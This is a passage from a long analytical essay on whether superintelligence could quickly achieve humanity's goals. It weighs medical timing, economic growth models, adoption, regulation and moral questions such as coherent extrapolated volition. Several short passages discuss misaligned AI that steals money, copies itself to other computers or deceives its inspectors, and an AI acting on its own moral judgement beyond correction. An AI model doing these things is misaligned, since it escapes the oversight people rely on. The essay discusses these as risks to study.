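| 0 | 97% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
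| 10 | 96% | 31% | 5.9 years | 14.6 years |
| 20 | 95% | 21% | 9.8 years | 18.5 years |

The acceptable risks come from comparing launching now with never launching, while the waits assume a 3% discount rate. Without discounting, a 20-year delay hardly matters, because 61% of people in this model survive it and then expect to live another 1,400 years. With discounting, the delay halves the acceptable risk and makes waiting to launch more attractive, because a failed launch still takes away people's ordinary remaining years immediately, while the reward for success is further away.

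If treatments took a long time to arrive, that would also weaken one of Bostrom's arguments for hurrying. He points out that the old and the sick should generally prefer an early launch, because they have less time to wait. But someone with a life expectancy of ten years has only about a 14% chance of surviving a 20-year delay, so the people with the most urgent need would mostly die before the treatments arrived.

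Bostrom's paper assumes that medicine will advance quickly and cites Amodei's essay among its sources for this, so it isn't independent evidence for the claim. Bostrom also leaves out future generations and says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom nevertheless reads it as a case for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65.

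Medical progress before superintelligence would also be a reason to wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a scenario in which AGI is ready to launch and the initial risk is 50%. The best pause is 1.3 years if people keep dying at today's rate, but 6.3 years if medical advances have already lowered the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds.

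## Economic growth, adoption and deliberate delay

New drugs, robots and solar panels change the world only as fast as companies make them, people buy them and governments allow them. Economists measure this activity as output, and their forecasts of how AI will affect it vary widely. In some growth models, world output rises by 30% a year or more once AI can replace human workers. Other economists expect AI to add about half a percentage point to ordinary annual growth of 2 or 3%. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about how far a few slow tasks can hold back everything else and how quickly people will let AI do their work.

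### From output to AI workers and back

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, ten times today's rate. At 30%, output would double about every 2.6 years. The growth rate has risen tenfold before, from about 0.3% a year in 1400 to 3% in 1900.

Davidson attributes the earlier acceleration to a feedback loop. New ideas raised output, the extra output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. Since then, income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year. AI could restart the loop, because an economy can use its output to build more AI workers, much as it once used it to feed more people.

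Growth speeds up in this loop because everyone can use the same idea at once. If an economy doubles its machines and AI workers, it can run a second copy of every factory, so output doubles even if nobody invents anything. Research effort also doubles. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate for the United States which implies that doubling research effort eventually makes the economy about 25% more productive. Doubling the inputs therefore eventually makes output about 2.5 times as large, so the economy can double them again sooner.

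The 25% corresponds to returns to research effort (r) of 0.32. A software-driven intelligence explosion needs r above 1 because the stock of chips is fixed. Here the number of machines also increases, so growth accelerates as long as doubling the machines and AI workers raises output by more than about 60%, not counting gains from new ideas.

Erdil and Besiroglu find that 30% annual growth is possible even without new technology, if AI workers are cheap enough. They estimated in 2023 that an AI as efficient as the human brain would need about $15,000 of chips and electricity to replace one worker. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output in machines and AI workers would just reach 30% growth. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, the price is $150,000, and the economy would have to invest all its output to grow that fast. Chips of a given power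 halve in price about every two and a half years, so eight years of progress would offset the tenfold increase. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots, which many jobs would also require.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates a feedback loop between AI investment and economic output. Investors pay for chips and research, and more computing power lets AI do more kinds of work. The chips run digital workers that produce output together with people and machines, and part of that output pays for more chips. While AI is taking over tasks, the simulated economy grows at 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year.

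*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes a simulation in which economic growth accelerates before AI can do every task. Growth exceeds 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. Potlogea and Ho then made the model more pessimistic by assuming that developers earn only part of the value of their research, investors doubt how far automation will go, and people who lose their jobs to AI never find other work. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak.

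The same model predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. It assumes that software can replace people at physical tasks without robots, and that enough computing power will eventually automate any task. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, adds that investment decisions in the model are made by a single planner acting in the interests of the whole economy. The simulation is reasonable evidence that the loop is strong, but very poor evidence about timing.

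Fast growth also wouldn't necessarily make most people rich. According to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh shows growth rising to 18% a year and wages falling by about 85% if AI can do all work within 20 years. To benefit, people who live on their wages would need to own some of the machines or receive some of the taxes on them.

The people who built these models were less confident of explosive growth than their models' results would suggest. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10% in his conclusion and at about 30% in an appendix, and Erdil and Besiroglu thought the odds were about even. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Erdil said he expected sustained growth above even 5% to be about 35 years away. His colleague Matthew Barnett expected it in 10 to 15 years, and was only 70 to 80% sure that cheap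 human-level AI would bring 30% growth.

### When nine-tenths of the work is free

Aghion, Jones and Jones gave the standard reason for doubt in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, building on an observation by the economist William Baumol. As machines make farm and manufactured goods cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on things that machines haven't made cheaper, such as many services. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their examples, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The economy approaches full automation, but growth stays steady and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income.

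Computers are a real example. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) repeats a comparison by Charles Jones, one of the three economists. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the economy consists of ten equally important tasks, and workers produce one unit of each. The tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. In that case output is the harmonic mean of the ten amounts:

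output = 10/(1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀)

With one unit of each task, output is 10/10, or 1. Suppose AI then makes nine of the ten tasks free and unlimited in supply. Their fractions shrink to zero while the tenth stays at 1, so output rises only tenfold, to 10/1, or 10.

That result assumes that the people who used to do the nine tasks now do nothing. If they all move to the tenth task, it has ten times as many workers, and output rises to 100. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that workers move this way, while Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, leave the remaining tasks unchanged in a similar calculation. The result depends just as much on the elasticity.

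| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Growth in output if displaced workers stay idle | If they all move to the last tenth of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | None | 10-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.75 | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from 0.45 to 0.87, but those measure how easily machines replace workers in the American economy, which isn't quite the same as how easily one task replaces another. Nobody has measured the elasticity for an economy in which most tasks are free, and the table shows that its value can change the answer by a factor of hundreds.

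Moving everyone to the remaining work would also take time. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that may need people for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. An accountant would need years of training to rewire a building. If the tenfold rise in output took ten years, growth would average 26% a year, which is close to explosive. If it took thirty years, growth would average 8%. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the last tenth of the work, which Jones and Tonetti put at about 0.5% a year.

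If machines can do the last tenth too, the ceiling disappears, because output then depends only on machines, and machines can make more machines. The growth rate is the share of output that people invest, times the yearly output per dollar of machinery, minus the share of machinery that wears out each year. Jones and Tonetti's figures for today are 20% investment, 40 cents of output per dollar of machinery and 5% wear, which give 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% growth. If better designs double the output per dollar, growth rises to 11%, and if they double it again, to 27%. At 27% a year, output grows tenfold in less than ten years and keeps growing at that rate until materials, energy or room run short.

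So the step from 90% to 100% automation could matter more than all the automation before it. Some historical evidence supports this. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never given them new tasks, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

Their forecasts depend on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would otherwise be. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Growth then explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

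The measurements behind these forecasts are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when machines took over each task, a method they call heroic. They estimate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

A more basic difficulty is that neither scenario describes superintelligence arriving in the next few years. Both take the speed of automation from history, and for most of that history people did the inventing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, largely because automation will come earlier than Jones allows for. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between the two camps largely to weak links. RAND,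 a policy research organisation, takes a middle position. It found that growth would be 3.8 percentage points a year higher in a world where AI can replace people entirely than in one where it only assists them. On top of 2% growth, that would double output about every 12 years.

### Slow institutions and fast users

AI that can do a task doesn't change anything until somebody uses it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption will take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or managers want evidence before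 they trust it.

The economist Tyler Cowen reached a similar view in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). Government, health care and education make up a large part of a modern economy and change slowly, and as other industries become more efficient, these slow ones become a larger share of the economy. He guessed that AI would add half a percentage point a year to growth. Over 40 years, growth of 2.5% instead of 2% would make people about 22% richer, which is a large gain but far short of achieving humanity's ultimate goals within years.

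The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It pointed out that people, including professionals in cautious fields, were already adopting AI very quickly without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. A commenter on the group's blog replied that using a chatbot is different from putting an AI in charge of a real process. The commenter still has to sign some documents in pen and fax them, even though the people involved started using e-mail four decades ago.

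The figures for 2026 support both sides. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in September, up from 100 million in 2023, so about one person in seven uses its products every week. Few technologies have spread so fast. But employment has fallen only slightly in call centres, where chatbots can replace people most directly. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the Philippines, contact centres and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times.

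A 5.3% fall in employment over almost three years is slower than we would expect if the world were about to change completely. But employment responds late. Companies may stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone, and the AI of 2024 was much worse at the job. Revenue may be a better guide to how useful AI is. Erdil said on the Epoch AI podcast that he had become less sceptical mainly because OpenAI's revenue kept roughly tripling each year. He expected it to reach $12 billion in 2025, which is only about 0.01% of world output.

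The comparison with electricity also has a weak point, because a superintelligence, unlike an electric motor, could redesign the factory around itself by planning the new layout, writing the software and training the staff. A system that fits into an office as easily as a new employee would need far less reorganisation than earlier machines did. Owners would still have to approve and pay for the changes, and accept responsibility if they went wrong. Adoption would therefore probably be much faster than with electricity, but slowest in hospitals, courts and government offices, where responsibility matters most.

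### Slowing down on purpose

Some delays come from slow factories or cautious customers, but others are deliberate. In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

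The delay from these steps is small compared with the years in the strong claim. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) calculates that the postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the six weeks, and other companies haven't stopped.

OpenAI proposed limits that could last much longer. The Next Web reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits would change over time. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within such a limit and still make a much stronger model. Rival companies, and eventually rival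 countries, would also have to agree to the proposal.

Voters have begun to slow the construction of data centres. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures about data centres in ten American states on 3 November 2026, and voters opposed the data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Developers can often build somewhere else, so each vote has less effect on the overall pace of AI than on the project it blocks. If most places voted the same way, companies would have to build abroad or wait for power and land in the few places that still welcomed them.

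Congress could do more. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law, that would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it became law in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028. By then, some forecasters expect AI to have replaced the best human AI researchers.

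Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. The economic and military rewards are huge, and the cost of training a given AI keeps falling, so enforcement would require ever more surveillance of ever more people. They expect something like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. Britain tried to keep its industrial technology from other countries by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Smugglers took both abroad anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up.

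Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether rules could hold back growth for several decades, but a much shorter delay could falsify the claim that superintelligence would achieve humanity's goals within years. Britain's bans lasted about sixty years, and even an imperfectly enforced ban of five or ten years would be long enough to matter. Such a delay would not necessarily be a mistake, since in Bostrom's calculations even people alive today can gain from waiting several years for safer AI.

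### If superintelligence doesn't wait for customers

Slow adoption by existing businesses might hold back a superintelligence less than other technologies, because its developer could use it to run new businesses instead of selling it to existing ones. It could design products, hire contractors, order machinery and open factories wherever the law allowed. Most of the slow institutions Cowen describes would then matter less, because the new companies would compete with the old ones without waiting for them to change.

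Davidson notes that a single country that removed the obstacles to growth would be enough. Suppose a country with 1% of world output let machines build freely and doubled its output every year, while everyone else grew by 3%. After seven years, it would produce more than the rest of the world combined. Other governments would have strong reasons to copy it or stop it long before then. The calculation assumes that the country could import enough chips, ores and machine tools, so the countries that sell them could slow its growth.

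Rules about release would do little to stop a company from using a superintelligence internally. A law like the MONITOR Act applies when a model is released to the public, and by then the company may already have spent months using it to design its successor. Limits on training apply before the system exists, while people can still count the chips and inspect the data centers. These limits are therefore the most likely to delay superintelligence, but only if they cover every company that could build it.

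Some goals couldn't be achieved until people cooperated. A superintelligence could open its own laboratory, but it couldn't end ageing unless patients agreed to take the treatment.

All of this assumes that the system respects property and the law. One that pursued aims nobody intended might steal money, copy itself to other computers or deceive the people inspecting it, and slow adoption by customers would offer no protection. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may speed up the risks while they slow the benefits. AI has to improve nearly every part of an economy to make it ten times richer, but it may be able to do great damage by breaking only one part, such as the financial system.

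## Which ultimate goal, and who decides

If superintelligence produced inventions that worked, and if factories built them and people accepted them, humanity would have the means to reach almost any goal that physics allows, but somebody would still have to choose one. People or machines would have to find out what is worth wanting, enough people would have to agree on it, and the AI would have to pursue it. The first two tasks are nearly done for ending disease, which almost everyone already wants, but hardly anyone has started on them for the best possible future.

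### Leaving the question to the machine

The simplest hope is that a superintelligence would discover the right goal by itself. Yudkowsky believed this in the late 1990s. In the same list of questions and answers where he looked forward to seeing the ultimate ends of existence, he wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos was "to become or create our successors". He admitted he had no idea what life was for, but thought he could show that building a superintelligence was right anyway.

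Yudkowsky's argument began with two possibilities, that something has value or that nothing does. If nothing does, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility can't affect a decision. Let p be the probability that something has value, and V the advantage of one action over another if so. The expected advantage is pV + (1 − p) × 0, which equals pV. The same action is better however small p is, so a person can act as if life has a meaning. He thought that a superintelligence would be best placed to find out what that meaning was, and that it would then do what was right.

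Yudkowsky began to doubt this in 2000. As he recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he realized that some people, probably including Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute, might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. People would then still have something to lose, so the zero in his calculation was wrong. He set out to design a backup morality for that case, and working on the details slowly changed his mind about the main case too. He had assumed, without noticing, that whatever is right must be able to persuade every possible mind. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) called his old view "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder".

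He later explained the difficulty in *Could Anything Be Right?*. Someone who doesn't know whether death is bad, and has no idea what would help settle the matter, has given the word "bad" no meaning. An AI that starts with no values would be in the same position, and more intelligence wouldn't help it.

In his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at finding ways to achieve goals. A superintelligence could therefore want only to make paperclips, and its intelligence would just help it make more of them. It could consider changing its goal, but it would judge the change by the goal it already had, and pursuing human welfare instead would produce fewer paperclips.

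Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely a real AI is to be indifferent to people. Developers train today's systems on human writing, which may well give the systems something like human values. But if Bostrom is right, those values have to come from the training, because intelligence doesn't guarantee them.

Moral realists, who think some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes, reply that people whose brains evolved for chipping handaxes have designed nuclear plants and discovered that the suffering of strangers matters. A mind that outdid us in every other subject but never noticed that suffering is bad would have a strange gap in its abilities. Once it noticed, it would presumably revise its goals.

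Moral realists may be right that a superintelligence would know what is good, but it would also have to care about doing it. Internalists think that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong has at least some motive to avoid it, while externalists think a person can believe this and have no such motive. If the externalists are right, an AI could understand ethics better than any human and still pursue an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips. Even if the internalists are right, the AI's moral motive might be too weak to outweigh its other motives. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people might avoid learning moral facts that would make them act against their own interests. They also expect the true morality, if there is one, to seem weird or even alien to most people.

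Training could be an obstacle too. Moorhouse sees no reason in principle why an AI couldn't reason about morality as people do, but he notes in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that skills are much easier to train when there are many uncontroversial right answers to learn from. Ethics has few, so an AI might learn to tell people what they want to hear. METR's finding that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments is consistent with this worry, although it is a single result and models will improve.

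### What people would want if they knew more

If an AI can't work out the goal from reason alone, it might learn it from people. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside. The diamond is actually in box B, so giving Fred the box he asked for wouldn't get him what he wants.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to all of humanity. An AI would model every person and predict what each would want after learning more, thinking for longer and becoming more like the person they wish they were. The model would include people's influence on one another, since nobody forms values alone. The AI would then act on the predicted wishes that people share.

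Yudkowsky lists three reasons for the AI to hold back: a prediction may have many possible outcomes (spread), a person's wishes may contradict each other (muddle), and the predicted wish may be too far from the person's current thinking for them to understand (distance). Preventing something needs less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that make no sense to us. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

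The AI would also consider how strongly and clearly people hold a preference, not just how many hold it. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The programmers would get no more say than anyone else.

The main attraction of this plan is that it allows for moral growth. Many societies once treated slavery as normal, and an AI that had permanently adopted their values would have kept it going. Yudkowsky wanted a system that would find out in advance which of today's habits will horrify our descendants. He also meant the plan only as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace. His own views were changing quickly too, and he wrote that parts of the essay were obsolete two days after he finished it.

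Someone still has to decide how far to extrapolate, whose minds to include and how much agreement is enough. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *What I Think, If Not Why* objected that a preference for choices made by a fair process is still the designer's own preference. This is true, but it is equally true of every other proposal, including doing nothing. Designers can't avoid influencing the outcome, but some designs give them much less influence than others.

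The more serious difficulty is that people's wishes might not agree even after extrapolation. Yudkowsky says the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down safely if the result is too chaotic. This precaution is sensible, but it would leave humanity without its ultimate goal, and nobody can know in advance how often the AI would have to stop.

### A long reflection and a short deadline

Another approach is for people to do the thinking themselves. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), proposed that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and then take a long time to work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill defended a similar idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Supporters of this "long reflection" usually imagine it lasting centuries or longer.

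If the goal takes centuries to identify, no AI can achieve it within years, however good its factories are. How much this delay matters depends on what people want. About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach of a civilisation that starts from Earth, and the expansion of the universe puts three or four more out of reach each year. Reflecting for 1,000 years would therefore lose about 3,500 galaxies, or one in six million. Someone who wants to fill the universe with the best possible lives would lose very little by taking that time to choose well.

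People alive now could die waiting for new medicine. At today's death rate, a century's delay would mean about six billion deaths. But curing malaria doesn't require settling moral philosophy first. It would be reasonable to deliver health and abundance first and leave hard-to-reverse choices until later, such as who owns other star systems and what new kinds of minds to create. *Summary of William MacAskill's “Better Futures”* describes a society in this position, which MacAskill calls a "viatopia", as being in a temporary state from which it can guide itself towards a near-best future. On this plan, superintelligence would quickly fulfil several of humanity's oldest wishes, but the final goal would still be a long way off.

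AI might make the reflection itself much faster than deliberation by a human committee. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person could eventually run billions of simulations of their own thinking, each covering millions of years of reflection from a different starting point.

People would still have to accept whatever answer AI reached about the ultimate goal. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. They also imagine someone choosing a birthday present for their partner. That person may suspect that after countless years of reflection they would no longer favour their partner over a stranger, and would spend the money differently. Most people would buy the present anyway. Reflection is therefore another process in which AI could speed up the thinking enormously while people remained slow to accept the conclusions.

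A fast takeoff could also force people to decide before they are ready. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines a century's events compressed into a decade. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his response to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course. Superintelligent advisers might improve such decisions, but leaders would still need time to understand the advice. If the first companies to reach the asteroids kept them, that could settle who decides how space resources are used before any long reflection had begun.

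### How small is the target?

In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that only a small share of possible futures are near-best. They measure futures against a benchmark so good that only one possible future in 10,000 would be better. A near-best future, or "eutopia", has at least 90% of the benchmark's value, and a "mostly-great" future has at least half.

These percentages come from comparing gambles, with extinction valued at zero. If a coin toss between the benchmark and extinction is better than the certainty of a particular future, that future is worth less than half the benchmark and isn't mostly-great.

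By this strict standard, even a future that sounds wonderful might fail. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live as they like, on Earth or elsewhere, without war, pollution or much animal suffering. Those people might treat digital minds as property, ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural, or settle only one solar system when there could have been billions of times as many happy lives. None of these mistakes would be obvious to the people making them, just as slave owners often saw nothing wrong with slavery.

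No choice of ultimate goal is safe under every moral view. If pleasure is all that matters, a universe full of blissful machines could be ideal, and a society devoted to art and friendship would waste most of its resources. If knowledge, friendship and freedom also matter, that universe of machines would lack almost everything of value.

The essay uses a simple model to show how one flaw can spoil an otherwise good future. It treats the future's value as the product of several factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, each averages 0.5, but their product averages only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future more valuable than 99.9% of the others has a value of about 0.48. If we take that as the best we could hope for, only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half that.

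This assumes the factors are independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be good at deciding how many people there should be. At the other extreme, if all five factors always had the same value, about 13% of futures would be worth at least half as much as the best feasible one. That is still a small share, though nearly nine times larger than if the factors were independent.

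The model also leaves out the worst futures, those with negative value, because a product of positive numbers can't be negative. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's “Better Futures”*, a response to the essay's series, calls this a major mistake, since people might spread suffering wildlife through space or mistreat digital minds on an enormous scale. Moorhouse replies that he and MacAskill don't think negative futures are unlikely or unimportant, but left them out to keep the argument focused. If the critic is right, giving humanity more power could do harm even if everyone survives.

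MacAskill and Moorhouse's second argument doesn't depend on the model. If value adds up, so that two equally happy galaxies are twice as good as one, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Filling every galaxy wouldn't be enough either, because the best uses of matter and energy are probably far better than ordinary good ones.

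MacAskill and Moorhouse find that most views that put a ceiling on value are just as demanding as those without one, though for a different reason, even if one happy solar system already gets halfway to the ceiling. If good and bad things count separately and have equal limits, one solar system full of misery also goes halfway to the limit of badness. A civilisation could then fill 10²² star systems with flourishing, leave a single one miserable, and lose half of the value it had achieved. A mostly-great future becomes easy to reach only if good and bad cancel out before the ceiling applies. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that version implausible because, near the balance point, one extra happy solar system could turn a future as bad as extinction into a near-perfect one.

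Some readers will think these results count against the moral theories instead. If value simply adds up, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, yet few people would take that bet. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, and they show that much depends on how people combine theories they are unsure about. In one example, someone gives equal weight to three theories, two of which value the common-sense utopia at 0.8 and the third at almost nothing. The average is 0.53, just enough for the utopia to count as mostly-great. Other reasonable ways of comparing the theories give very different answers.

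A reader in the discussion thread agreed that the island is small but questioned aiming for it, since on MacAskill and Moorhouse's own account humanity will probably miss. The reader suggested that it might be wiser to improve the ship, meaning society's institutions and moral judgement, so that it moves reliably towards better waters. This seems right as practical advice, and MacAskill's viatopia is a similar idea. But a society that follows this advice may never reach a final goal, or know whether it has reached one.

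Moorhouse also warns that a low percentage does not imply misery. A future with one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value could still be far better than today's world, and all the joy and freedom in it would be real. Someone who considers the common-sense utopia humanity's ultimate goal can therefore accept most of *No Easy Eutopia* and still expect superintelligence to achieve that goal.

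### Agreement, trade and threats

Even if only a small fraction of possible futures are morally good, people could reach one if they agreed on what to aim for and cared enough to try. Similarly, hardly any arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for the ones that do.

Most people today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But those things help with almost any plan, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. Forethought's essay on convergence compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same place will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will put them far apart.

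Superintelligent advisers could resolve many disputes that turn out to be about facts, such as whether legalising euthanasia would lead to abuse. They might not be able to settle the rest. If there are no moral facts, people who start from different moral views have no reason to reach the same conclusions, however carefully they think. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are the most pleasurable, including many that no human has ever had.

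Wealth might make people more generous, since there is only so much anyone can usefully buy for themselves, but the evidence for this is weak so far. Billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. A very rich future would also offer new things to buy for oneself, such as thousands of extra years of bliss or more galaxies than a rival has.

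MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and would be content with the Milky Way, while a small group wants as many happy lives as possible. The majority could keep our galaxy and let the minority have the others, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. This works best when people value different things, and badly when two groups both want every galaxy for different purposes.

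The same freedom to bargain would make threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture vast numbers of them unless animal lovers handed over their share of the galaxies. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the value of the future.

After weighing these arguments, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of below 1%. The new estimate is a judgement about very uncertain questions. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's “Better Futures”* challenges an assumption behind it, made in the essay on convergence, that people would find moral truth by reflecting. If they perceive it through some moral sense instead, an AI without that sense could lead them astray, however well it reasoned.

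### Getting the system to pursue it

Even if everyone shared a goal, developers would still have to make an AI pursue it. The strong claim requires more than an AI that follows clear orders. The AI must keep pursuing the right aims when nobody can check its work, and so must its successors after it redesigns itself. It must also correctly handle what nobody thought to specify.

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay gives an example of how this could fail. Developers train an AI to make people smile, and once it is powerful enough, it fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A list of moral principles wouldn't solve the problem. He supposes that human psychology contains hundreds of drives and that programmers copy the ten most important. The AI would then ignore the rest, and might keep people safe by taking away their liberty.

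Developers also face a choice between obedience and moral judgement. If an AI does exactly what its controllers ask, they still have to work out what is worth wanting, and they bring their prejudices to that task. An AI that acts on its own moral conclusions might choose better, but nobody could correct it if it was wrong. An intermediate design would argue with its controllers and refuse to do serious harm, but would still let them switch it off. This is probably safer, but it makes the process depend on slow human decisions again.

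If alignment fails completely, humanity could miss its goals altogether rather than reach them late. A superintelligence with the wrong aims could still invent, build and expand as fast as the most optimistic forecasts suggest. That speed would make the failure worse, because people would have less time to notice the mistake.

An AI that obeys perfectly gives enormous power to whoever commands it, a danger MacAskill and Moorhouse call the risk of human takeover. They were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator would probably discover what was good and bring it about. The dictator would have to seek moral advice, understand it and make some personal sacrifice to follow it, which few dictators in history have shown much interest in doing.

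A wider distribution of power would also help if most powerful people had the wrong values. Suppose one person in a hundred would end up with the right moral view and act on it. A group of ten people chosen at random has about a 10% chance of including such a person. A group of a thousand would almost certainly include several, and they could trade with the rest. But the people who end up controlling AI won't be a random sample, and the qualities that got them there may have little to do with moral insight.

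*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and agreeing on how to share power before superintelligence exists. Before then, rivals don't know which of them will win, so they all have a reason to accept a fair division. Once one of them has won, it has much less reason to share. A superintelligence might be able to draft an excellent constitution, but by then the winner might not need to adopt it.

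### What nobody else can deliver

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines the outcome the strong claim predicts, with every practical problem solved. Machines do all jobs better than people, but Bostrom thinks unemployment is the easier part of the problem, since people could fill their days with hobbies, learning and family. He worries more about what he calls deep redundancy, in which people might have no practical reason to do anything because everything is immediately available. Nobody would need to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge directly into their brain. Robots might even be better than parents at bringing up children.

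His answer is fairly hopeful. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, such as the goal in golf of getting a ball into a hole by hitting it with a club. A machine couldn't achieve that goal for the golfer by dropping the ball in. Other purposes would come from relationships and traditions. For example, someone who wants their sister at their wedding wouldn't accept a more entertaining robot instead.

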